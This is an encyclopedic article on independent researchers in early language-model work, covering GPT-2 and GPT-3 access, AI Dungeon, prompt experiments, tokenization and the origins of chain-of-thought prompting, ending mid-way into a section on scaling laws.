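# Independent researchers in early work on large language models

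## Who worked outside the labs, and with what

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT and other AI assistants run on such models. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the leading models, and people in the field call these companies labs. Between 2019 and 2023, much of the early exploration of language models happened outside the labs. Programmers, students, freelance writers and hobbyists tried out ways of instructing the models, trained open copies of models that OpenAI had kept private, and looked for ways to read the models' internal activity. They published on forums, chat servers and personal websites. Hardly any of them could have trained a leading model, so what they could study depended on what a lab had released or whose hardware they could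 borrow.

### How a language model works

A model processes text as tokens, often words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The starting text is called the prompt.

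Journalists at The Guardian gave GPT-2 the opening sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the clocks strike thirteen on a cold April day. ArtsJournal's *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Write Fiction. Should Novelists Be Worried?* reprinted the continuation, which began "I was in my car on my way to a new job in Seattle". A few sentences later the narrator was a teacher in rural China in 2045. Each sentence follows plausibly enough from the one before, but the story is already incoherent.

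GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens *j*.

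The numbers that determine what each layer does are the model's weights, also called parameters. They start out random. During training the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average error,

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. For GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the text came from 8 million web pages. Reddit users had linked to each of them, in posts that earned at least three points of "karma", the site's measure of approval.

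GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in a text, but Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in their technical paper on the model that it had also learned to do other tasks. On a test of answering questions about a document, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. This made such models unusually open to amateurs, because no list existed of what they could do and a person could discover something new by typing in a prompt.

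A model with only this training is a base model. It hasn't been trained to be helpful, and may well continue a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. A base model fine-tuned on poems, for example, will write poems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Today's chat assistants have had both kinds of further training, but most of the models that outsiders studied before late 2022 were base models.

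### Who counts as independent

An independent researcher is someone who worked on language models outside a lab and without a university post in the subject. Volunteers with a day job are independent as long as their employer is not a lab, and so are undergraduates working in their own time. A doctoral student in machine learning is a borderline case, because the university pays for this kind of research. People living on donations or grants qualify, though some grants come with a good deal of structure. *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, an essay on research with GPT-3, describes testing the model in January 2023 from the London office of SERI-MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. Its author had an office and colleagues but did not work for a lab. Former lab staff count for what they did after leaving, but they are also borderline, because they had training and contacts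 that a self-taught programmer lacked. Salaried staff at small non-profits are borderline too.

The best record of where these people came from concerns EleutherAI, a group that formed on the chat service Discord in July 2020 to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that its early members were mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They were unpaid, and the group had no formal membership, so anyone who turned up belonged. Phang and colleagues also report, anecdotally and without numbers, that some people with little computer science and no research experience were leading projects or making core contributions within weeks. By 2022, however, three of the paper's five authors also listed a university affiliation (New York University, Cambridge and Brown).

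EleutherAI (2021) collected reminiscences from its volunteers for its first anniversary. Laurence Golding, a web developer, joined out of boredom after seeing a Reddit post and spent the next month scraping and processing data. Janko Prester, a front-end engineer, got involved because the machine-learning people needed JavaScript and hated writing it. Stella Biderman signed as a mathematician and AI researcher, and Eric Hallahan as an undergraduate. Shivanshu Purohit credited friends from the group with helping him get his first stable job. These accounts come from people who stayed and enjoyed the work. Phang and colleagues admit that volunteers drifting off was a problem, and the collection has no accounts from those who did.

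Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, had started alone a year earlier. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) describes himself as an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no funding, who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. He was also affiliated with the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry, where he worked on recognising features in images of neurons, so even he was not fully independent. His attempt to reproduce GPT-2 took about 200 hours and cost him between €600 and €800 of his own money.

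Gwern Branwen, who publishes as Gwern, describes himself in *About Gwern* as a freelance writer and researcher who lives frugally on monthly reader donations through Patreon and some old Bitcoin. He had no degree course or job to fit the work around. He had built a machine-learning workstation with two consumer graphics cards, from parts that cost about $3,800 in 2017. It was powerful for an individual's machine, but already too small for the largest version of GPT-2.

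### GPT-2's weights, in four instalments

OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training code and its dataset, citing the risk that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published only a much smaller version and the code for generating text. In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a policy of staged release, publishing successively larger models and watching for misuse between releases.

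| Released in 2019 | Weights | Layers | Approximate size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 12 | 0.5 GB |
| May | 355 million | 24 | 1.5 GB |
| August | 774 million | 36 | 3 GB |
| November | 1,558 million | 48 | 6 GB |

(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, and both pairs of figures turn up in writing from the time.)

By August, withholding GPT-2 was becoming less effective. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, though none had published a full-size model. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that OpenAI completed its staged release on 5 November by publishing the full model. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, so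 the added risk looked small.

Outsiders had the most access to a model when they could download its weights. Anyone who had downloaded GPT-2 could run it without permission, fine-tune it, and read every number passed between its layers, and nobody could revoke that access. This is why outsiders began studying the insides of models with GPT-2, even though far stronger models already existed. However, the weights did not reveal how OpenAI had produced them. Leahy had to guess the learning-rate schedule and how OpenAI had joined separate documents together, and to collect a new set of web pages. Outsiders mostly could not answer questions about what training had done to the model or exactly what text it had been trained on.

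### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it kept GPT-3's. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) instead announced an API, a service through which approved users sent text to the company's servers and got a continuation back. The company said it kept the weights because income from the API would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off customers who misused the service. On the second point, GPT-3 fills 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which would take more than thirty graphics cards like the two in Gwern's workstation.

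The beta was free for its first two months but open only to customers whom OpenAI judged qualified, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications by 22 September. A separate programme for academics also had tens of thousands of applicants, but OpenAI was starting it with very few researchers and gave priority to applications on fairness and representation. Gwern got access to the beta in the first month. Purohit was still one of the "salty people" without access when first visiting EleutherAI that August. The waiting list lasted seventeen months, until OpenAI (2021) dropped it on 18 November 2021 for developers in supported countries.

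Researchers with API access could run as many prompts as they could pay for and see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step, which was enough for careful experiments on behaviour. The first users could not fine-tune the model, although OpenAI had advertised this, and nobody outside the company could ever see the layers. Experiments were also harder to repeat reliably than with a downloaded model, because OpenAI was constantly upgrading the technology behind the service, as it told customers. It could also withdraw a model altogether. *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, whose subtitle includes "the final days of open GPT-3 research", concerns odd behaviour that appeared reliably in GPT-3 but not in the smaller open models, so nobody outside OpenAI could keep studying it without the API.

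### The way round through AI Dungeon

People on the waiting list for the GPT-3 API soon found they could use the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Nick Walton had first built at a student hackathon. The player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. In mid-2020 Walton added a GPT-3-based model called Dragon for paying subscribers. Since they could type anything, they could use the game as a cheap, unofficial GPT-3 terminal. A participant in *GPT-3 model discussion*, a thread on a neuroscience forum, used it to have the model continue Dr. Seuss. The pseudonymous writer janus, whose essays on GPT-3 later found many readers, also started with AI Dungeon before getting access to the API.

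AI Dungeon was a poor scientific instrument. On 2 August Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), explained that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, to stop people using the game as a back door to the API. Anyone who had pasted in a test question and judged GPT-3 by the first answer had therefore been judging GPT-2. Later replies did come from GPT-3, but from a version fine-tuned on text adventures, with certain tokens disabled and the ends of some passages trimmed off. This version also took in only the last thousand or so tokens, about half of what GPT-3 could handle. A success in AI Dungeon was therefore some evidence that GPT-3 could do a task, but a failure was very weak evidence that it could not.

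### Borrowed computing

The weights were of limited use without a machine to run them on, and fine-tuning needs far more memory than generating text. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, the computer stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its current adjustment and two running averages. At four bytes per number, these take up about 24 gigabytes for the full GPT-2, not counting the memory needed to process the training text, while a good consumer graphics card of the time had 11 gigabytes.

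Google's Colab service gave people outside the labs free use of a graphics processor. It runs code notebooks on Google's machines through a web browser. A programmer named Neil Shepperd adapted OpenAI's published code so that it could fine-tune GPT-2, and Max Woolf, a data scientist, put the result in a notebook that needed almost no programming. A user uploaded a text file, waited about 45 minutes and had a small GPT-2 that imitated the text. Woolf warned users that Colab could generate text with the larger 774-million-weight model but could not fine-tune it, and that the full model would not run on some of Colab's processors. Sessions ended after 12 hours, and processors were not always available. One hobbyist wrote in *More notes on GPT-2 fine-tuning* that Colab had not provided a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip, for a whole weekend.

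For bigger jobs, Google lent TPUs directly through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, later called the TPU Research Cloud. Access seems to have been very informal. Whenever Leahy ran short of computing power, he told the people running the scheme, who usually gave him more without asking for qualifications or a formal application. He eventually got a pod, a large cluster of linked chips that he reckoned was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, and trained on it for about a week. Gwern and the programmer Shawn Presser used the same scheme when the full GPT-2 came out and would not fit on their own graphics cards. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* describes how they slowly fine-tuned it on poems with a "swarm" of donated TPUs.

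This was the only route open to outsiders that let them train a sizeable model from scratch, and so choose the data and keep a record of every step. The main drawbacks were delay and frustration. Leahy had never used a TPU before, and lost hours to a feature that Google had documented but not yet built. The full model did not fit in memory with the Adam optimizer, even with 16-bit numbers, so he switched to Adafactor, which needs less memory. His pod was also "preemptible", which means that Google could reclaim it at any moment for other work. The loaned hardware was enough for models with a few billion weights but not for one the size of GPT-3, so EleutherAI's volunteers had to find another donor for that. CoreWeave, a cloud company, promised them free graphics processors in January 2021.

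## Experiments with prompts on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Prompting a model didn't require this borrowed hardware, but a prompt alone didn't achieve much with GPT-2. Gwern found that the model might continue a poem for a few lines, produce the token that marks the end of a document, and then start a news article about Donald Trump. He suspected that verse was so rare in the training text that the model kept reverting to more common kinds of writing. He had to fine-tune the model to get poetry reliably.

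### Poems and chess from GPT-2

In early 2019 Gwern retrained the small public version of GPT-2 on 117 megabytes of English poetry from before 1923, as Slate Star Codex's *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (2019) reported. Scott Alexander, who wrote that blog, had failed to get rhyme or metre out of the unmodified model and had concluded that a program could not learn rhythm from text alone. Gwern's samples had both rhyme and metre, and Alexander withdrew the claim. One of the poems rhymes "hung" with "tongue" and "wood" with "flood". The second pair no longer rhymes, but poets used it for centuries, so the model could have learned it from the corpus without any information about how the words sound.

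Gwern then fine-tuned GPT-2 on folk tunes written in a text notation, and it produced new ones. In December 2019 Alexander asked him whether the same method would work for chess. Gwern passed the idea to Shawn Presser, who had a working version within a week. The training text was a large collection of games written as moves, such as "e2e4" for a pawn advancing two squares. To play, a person gave the model the game so far and took its continuation as the next move, and a filter removed illegal moves.

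Alexander, who plays chess once every couple of years, beat GPT-2 in 26 moves and published the game in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) on Slate Star Codex. GPT-2 opened sensibly, but on move 13 it put its queen on a5, where Alexander's queen could take it. A reader called ggreer pointed out that a queen on a5 often gives check to a white king on e1, but Alexander had moved his queen to e1. The model had apparently matched the moves to a familiar pattern without tracking where the pieces were. Gwern thought it would do much better if each training example gave the position as well as the move, so that the model did not have to reconstruct the board from the earlier moves.

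Another reader noted that GPT-2 was only predicting how the game would continue. If its opponent blundered, GPT-2 might play badly too, because the most likely continuation was a game between two bad players. Gwern later gave GPT-3 users similar advice about prose. A prompt full of typos is probably the start of a badly written document, so the model will continue it as one.

### GPT-3 without fine-tuning

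When Gwern got access to GPT-3 in June 2020, the API did not support fine-tuning, so he had to rely on prompts, which he expected to be a serious limitation. To imitate his own writing with GPT-2, he would have needed to fine-tune it on his essays, but with GPT-3 he only had to type "A new essay by Gwern Branwen (gwern.net):". His general method was to imagine that someone had already written the text he wanted and to supply its opening. To get a simple summary, for example, the prompt could say that a second-grader had asked what a passage meant.

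When Gwern asked GPT-3 for literary parodies, it would begin one and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. He fixed this by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody himself. GPT-3 finished it and then produced dozens more in the same format.

Sampling settings also affected the output. Temperature controls how often the program picks an unlikely token by dividing every logit by a number T before the softmax step. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 80% and 20% for two tokens become 94% and 6%. Gwern recommended a temperature close to 1 for fiction and a low one for questions with a single right answer. The API could also generate several continuations and return the one with the highest total probability. He found that this helped with factual questions but made poetry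 worse, because the most probable continuation was often a loop or a memorised poem. He never got a new version of "Jabberwocky" under any setting, even after he edited in lines where the sword bounced off the monster.

Gwern measured progress by how many samples he had to read before finding one worth showing. He needed a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, between 50 and 100 with the full GPT-2, and three to five with GPT-3. These counts are impressions and depend on his taste, but they give a better idea of the improvement than the published poems, all of which he had selected.

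### What a failed prompt shows

On 17 July 2020, Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3 users on Twitter that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," adapting a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra about testing programs for bugs. He wrote that when GPT-3 had seemed to fail him, he had nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked. Arram Sabeti made the same argument that month in a post on arr.am, *GPT-3* (2020). He ran four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story five times each and showed that the quality of the output varied radically with the wording.

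The argument is that a correct answer is stronger evidence about GPT-3's abilities than a wrong one. If GPT-3 answers correctly, and luck is an unlikely explanation, then something in its weights is sufficient for the task. If it answers wrongly, the cause may be the model, the wording, the temperature, or a prompt that resembles the start of a joke. Gwern compared this to intelligence tests, on which a child who dislikes the psychologist can easily get a low score, but hardly any child gets a high one by accident.

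There was good evidence that first attempts were misleading. In OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, the model scored about 49%, no better than guessing, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Matt Brockman, another early user, rewrote the prompt and reached 69%. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of language models, had used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. Douglas Summers-Stay retried the failed questions through the API, and GPT-3 solved half of them. Some of that gain would have appeared anyway, because a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes correctly answer questions that were chosen because it had failed them once.

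Taken strictly, Gwern's maxim means that no number of failures can show that a model lacks an ability. It is a useful warning, but it does little to settle arguments. Someone who keeps rewording a prompt until the right answer appears may have put the answer into the wording or got a lucky sample. Token probabilities offered a partial check. Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, which means deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The model gave "0" and "1" almost exactly equal probability, however many solved examples he put in the prompt. This is much stronger evidence of inability than a list of wrong answers, although it covers only one way of asking. Another user then reported that GPT-3 could follow a written-out procedure for parity almost perfectly.

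### Tokens, rhyme and arithmetic

Some failures persisted no matter how the prompt was worded. GPT-3 wrote convincing satire but rhymed only a little better than GPT-2. It could define a pun accurately but then write one whose words did not sound alike. Gwern attributed these failures to the way the model receives text.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 use a vocabulary that OpenAI built by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats. The 256 byte values, 50,000 merged units and one token marking the end of a document make a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Common words become single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. Gwern gives the example of "Sally", which is split into "Sal", "l" and "y". The model receives three identification numbers,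 and the number for "Sal" doesn't indicate that the word begins with an s.

A model can still learn spelling and sound indirectly, from the contexts in which tokens appear. But two rhyming words may share no tokens, so the model has to learn many rhyming pairs separately. This would explain why GPT-3 handled common rhymes well but did badly when users gave it an unusual word to rhyme.

Tokenization also obscures the digits in numbers. The string "10" may be one token or two, and "70710" may be a single token or any of several combinations. Adding in columns depends on knowing each digit's place, which the tokens hide unpredictably. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 25% at four digits and 9% at five. Brockman ran thousands of sums and found that accuracy rose several-fold when he wrote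 the numbers with commas. Commas break a number into groups of at most three digits, which the vocabulary encodes much more consistently. Gwern acknowledged another possible explanation, that people may use commas more often when they write out arithmetic, so the format could lead the model to draw on better examples.

Other experiments supported the token explanation. GPT-3 got better at anagrams when users put spaces between the letters, although this made the prompt about three times as long. It solved a letter puzzle of the form "abc is to abcd as ijk is to what?" only when the letters were spaced out. In 2021 the academic researchers Rodrigo Nogueira, Zhiying Jiang and Jimmy Lin trained a different model, T5, on numbers with each digit's place written beside it, and it learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits.

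The case for blaming tokenization was weaker for rhyme, because nobody found a format that fixed it. Gwern tried spacing out the letters and adding phonetic spellings, but neither produced a breakthrough. He correctly predicted that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently. He also expected larger models to improve only slightly, but later models rhyme well while still using tokens. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets and found that it often selects the rhyming word before it begins the line. Tokens made rhyme harder to learn, but more training and larger models could overcome this.

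### Do examples teach a task or locate it?

OpenAI titled its GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples before the real question, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. GPT-3 usually did better with examples, and the title suggested that it learned the task from them. In February 2021 two independent researchers, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, challenged this idea in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. Ten sentences are too few to learn French from, so if a model translates well after reading ten, they argued, it could already translate, and the examples mainly helped it select which of its abilities to use. A good description of the task might do this equally well.

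Reynolds and McDonell tested the idea by translating French into English with Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models on the API. They compared OpenAI's original prompt, which asked for the English translation of a sentence in question-and-answer form, with a "simple colon" prompt, which put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. They also wrote a prompt in which a masterful translator is about to translate the phrase flawlessly. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

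| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Examples helped a lot with OpenAI's wording, but with the simple colon prompt, ten examples added almost nothing and a single example made the translations worse. This is hard to explain if examples teach the model to translate. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that the model could treat one example as part of a continuing story, so that its content carried over into the next answer. The result surprised even Gwern, who had spent months telling people that OpenAI's prompts understated what the model could do.

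The experiment was small, using one language pair and two models, neither of which was the full GPT-3. The researchers compared their reruns on Babbage and Curie with OpenAI's published scores for models of 6.7 and 13 billion weights, and the published scores were mostly higher. The published models were probably bigger than Babbage and Curie, but the researchers could not have known this because OpenAI had not disclosed how large those two were. Leo Gao of EleutherAI later estimated from benchmark results that they had about 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. The size difference does not affect comparisons within the table, because each column uses the same model throughout.

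Later academic work supported Reynolds and McDonell's claim that the examples in a prompt often serve to locate a task the model has already learned. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones, and the accuracy of twelve models, including GPT-3, barely fell. The examples seemed to convey the format and the kind of text more than the right answers. But Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google (2023) found that large models given consistently reversed labels would often follow the reversal, which they could only have learned from the prompt. This supported OpenAI's claim that a large model can learn a new rule from examples.

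### AI Dungeon players and step-by-step answers

In July 2020 players of AI Dungeon found a more consequential trick, which was to have a character in the game work through a problem aloud. GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when asked for the answer directly, but its answers improved when some players used this method. On the message board 4chan they shared conversations in which Holo, a wolf-goddess from an anime series, solved arithmetic one step at a time. Another player used Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. On 17 July, the same day as Gwern's maxim, a Twitter user called kleptid posted similar dialogues, including one where the character found an answer by trying the possibilities in turn.

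Using a character did not guarantee success. One player wanted AI Dungeon to balance parentheses (close every open bracket in a string of symbols) and offered a character $1,000 to be trained. The character wrote something on a blackboard, and the narrator said it was correct without giving the answer. A story can continue well with just a description of success, so the player had to get the working into the text.

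In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Zachary Robertson took a more systematic approach. He wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, a method that solves a problem by reducing it to a smaller version of itself. The sum of a list is its first item plus the sum of the rest, and the sum of an empty list is zero.

Robertson began by asking GPT-3, through AI Dungeon, how to add up a list of numbers, and told it that the answer had two steps. Its explanation of the first step was poor but improved after further questions. He next split the work between two separate sessions. In one he used a prompt full of short exchanges about picking the first item from a list, which worked very well. In the other he had GPT-3 keep a running total. For the list 4, 9, 2, the first session would return 4 and the second would add it to zero. He would then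 give the first session the remaining 9, 2, and so on until the list was empty.

Addition was the weak part. GPT-3 managed small sums but made mistakes with larger ones, and Robertson reported that it "almost learned to carry" before its answers went wrong again. A complete run succeeded after he twice regenerated a reply that was not an answer. He had set himself rules beforehand, such as disclosing every regenerated reply, and he linked to the full sessions. But a reader who pasted in his opening question got only a suggestion to call a function named `recursive_sum()`. Robertson replied that the reader had stopped talking to GPT-3 too early.

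Robertson carried out much of the algorithm himself, deciding which session got which input and when to stop. The post showed that GPT-3 could do the parts of a task, and help propose them, when it could not reliably do the whole task at once. Robertson called the idea unoriginal. The word "amplify" comes from an existing AI safety proposal for answering hard questions by dividing them among many copies of a model.

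### Why writing out the steps helps

Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) offers a toy model in which a problem has n steps, a language model gets each one right with probability P, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is Pⁿ. For five steps, that chance is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% when P is 90% and 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% when P is 99%, so a modest improvement in each step makes a correct answer much more likely. The toy model also explains why weak language models gain little, since their individual steps go wrong too often.

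The model leaves out the possibility of noticing and correcting a mistake, and it does not explain why writing a step down should make it more reliable. Gwern attributed the gain in reliability to the transformer's design, in which every token gets one pass through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). A calculation that needs more successive operations than one pass allows cannot finish before the transformer has to produce its next token. If the transformer writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can read that result and continue from there. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023), and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024), later made this precise by proving that transformers that write intermediate tokens can solve problems believed to be beyond a transformer that must answer at once.

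Base models do not write out their working unprompted because people rarely do so. Most web pages that pose a sum give the answer straight after it, and a model trained to predict web pages will do the same. The players' dialogues made the working a natural part of the text.

### What the papers added

The idea of having a neural network write out its working is older than GPT-3. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues, at DeepMind and Oxford, published about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with worked solutions in ordinary English. They trained a network to generate the solution along with the operations that produced its numbers. It chose the right answer from five options 36.4% of the time, while the standard networks they tested scored between 20% and 21%, hardly better than guessing. Their system had to be trained on worked solutions, whereas the players got step-by-step answers from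 a general model, not trained for the purpose, by changing the text they gave it.

Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, published *Show Your Work* in November 2021. They had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. The tasks were long addition, evaluating polynomials, and predicting what a short program would do. Some of the models learned to use the scratchpad through fine-tuning and others from examples in the prompt.

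*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, followed in January 2022 and gave the technique its usual name. For most of the arithmetic tests, the prompt contained eight problems with short written solutions. In one, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution first works out that two cans hold six balls, then adds five and six to get eleven. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, showed in May 2022 that the examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked for the final answer in a second prompt.

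| Paper | Test | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues, prompted | Polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Nye and colleagues, fine-tuned | Polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Wei and colleagues | School maths problems (GSM8K) | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Kojima and colleagues | School maths problems (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | Multi-step arithmetic (MultiArith) | 17.7% | 78.7% |

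(Wei's figures are for Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and Kojima's for a version of GPT-3, so the rows don't rank the methods.)

Wei and colleagues also tested explanations that the players could only guess at. One was that the extra tokens helped just by giving the model more passes through its layers. To test this, they had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots in place of the working. It scored 6.4%, against 6.5% for direct answers and 14.3% with real steps. It scored 6.1% when the working came after the answer, so the benefit did not come only from having more relevant text in the prompt. They also found that small models gained nothing and often got worse, writing fluent solutions that made no sense. The gains became clear only at around 100 billion weights. This fits the toy model and explains why nobody had seen the effect with GPT-2.

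Wei and colleagues credited Ling's paper with the idea of solving word problems through written steps, and grouped their own work with Nye's. Neither Wei's paper nor Nye's credits the AI Dungeon players. Kojima and colleagues compared several phrases on MultiArith, including "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which scored 72.2%. They attributed that phrase to Reynolds and McDonell, and noted that Reynolds and McDonell had not measured its effect. Reynolds and McDonell had cited both Robertson's post and kleptid's tweets, so the players' discovery reached the academic literature within seven months, but through two people who were themselves outsiders.

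### The claim that 4chan invented AI reasoning

In April 2026 the journalist Alex Reisner published an article in The Atlantic called *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'*. He wrote in his summary that AI companies are "just copying" a trick that 4chan gamers "invented" in 2020. IEEE Spectrum instead credits a Google team with introducing chain-of-thought prompting in 2023, though the team published its work in 2022.

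Reisner's date is well supported. The tweets of 17 July 2020 came sixteen months before Nye's paper and eighteen before Wei's, and Reynolds and McDonell's citations show that people outside the game had noticed the discovery by February 2021. The evidence that 4chan was first is weaker. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a chronological reading list, places three 4chan items before the tweets but dates them only to 2020. *NN Inner Monologue* credits early users of the API as well as AI Dungeon players. Thousands of people were trying the same new model that month, so several may have found the trick independently.

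The players can fairly be said to have invented the technique of prompting a general language model to write out the steps so that it solves problems better, since theirs is the earliest dated record of it. They did not invent all machine reasoning in written steps, which Ling and colleagues had working in 2017. The players also had only examples of the technique working, whereas Google's researchers measured its effect. A screenshot of Holo getting a sum right does not show how often she got one wrong, whether the steps or the conversation had helped, or whether the technique worked on anything besides arithmetic.

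"Just copying" has the least support. Gwern, who was promoting the trick on his GPT-3 page in 2020, puts "rediscovered" in quotation marks when he describes the later papers. Researchers at Google could well have seen the page, which was widely read, but a missing citation does not show that they took the idea from it. They could also have got it from Ling's paper, or could easily have thought of it themselves, since people teach arithmetic by asking students to show their working.

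### From prompts to reasoning models

Today's reasoning models write out long reasoning without being prompted to. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and called its reasoning a "chain of thought", the term from Wei's paper. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI described only in outline.

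The Chinese lab DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. For its R1-Zero model it started with a base model and a fixed prompt that asked for reasoning first and an answer second. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program gave a reward r for a correct final answer in the right format. DeepSeek then scored each solution against the others in its group,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / standard deviation(r),

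and adjusted the weights to make solutions with a positive score more likely. If four out of sixteen solutions earn a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the four score about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Nothing in this scheme specifies what the working should look like. Over the course of training R1-Zero's solutions grew longer and it began to go back and check earlier steps. Its score on the same olympiad qualifier rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

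DeepSeek's prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering, recognisably descends from the 2020 trick, but its training method does not. A player had to find wording that made good working likely, whereas DeepSeek's procedure found good working by trial and error and built it into the weights. Eric Zelikman and colleagues (2022) linked the two approaches with STaR, a method that prompted a model for written steps, kept those that led to a correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. They cited Nye and Wei and used GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI's volunteers, which was a second contribution by independent researchers to this line of research.

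Researchers still dispute how much reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better. With hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. This is close to what Gwern had argued about prompts in 2020. But the study used fairly small open models, and labs have since trained much larger ones for far longer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, in a single attempt, but describes the science of how such models reason as far from settled.

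## Analyses of scaling from published results

Before the API opened, outsiders could only read about GPT-3 in OpenAI's paper, which had dozens of graphs comparing eight models of different sizes. The writers Gwern and nostalgebraist drew nearly opposite conclusions from those graphs.

### Gwern's case for scaling

Gwern set out his view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he began in 2020 as a commentary on the paper. According to the hypothesis, once researchers have a design that works at any size, such as the transformer, they can get more and more sophisticated behaviour just by training larger networks on more data. His main evidence was a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources spent on training it. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings, OpenAI had found

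loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

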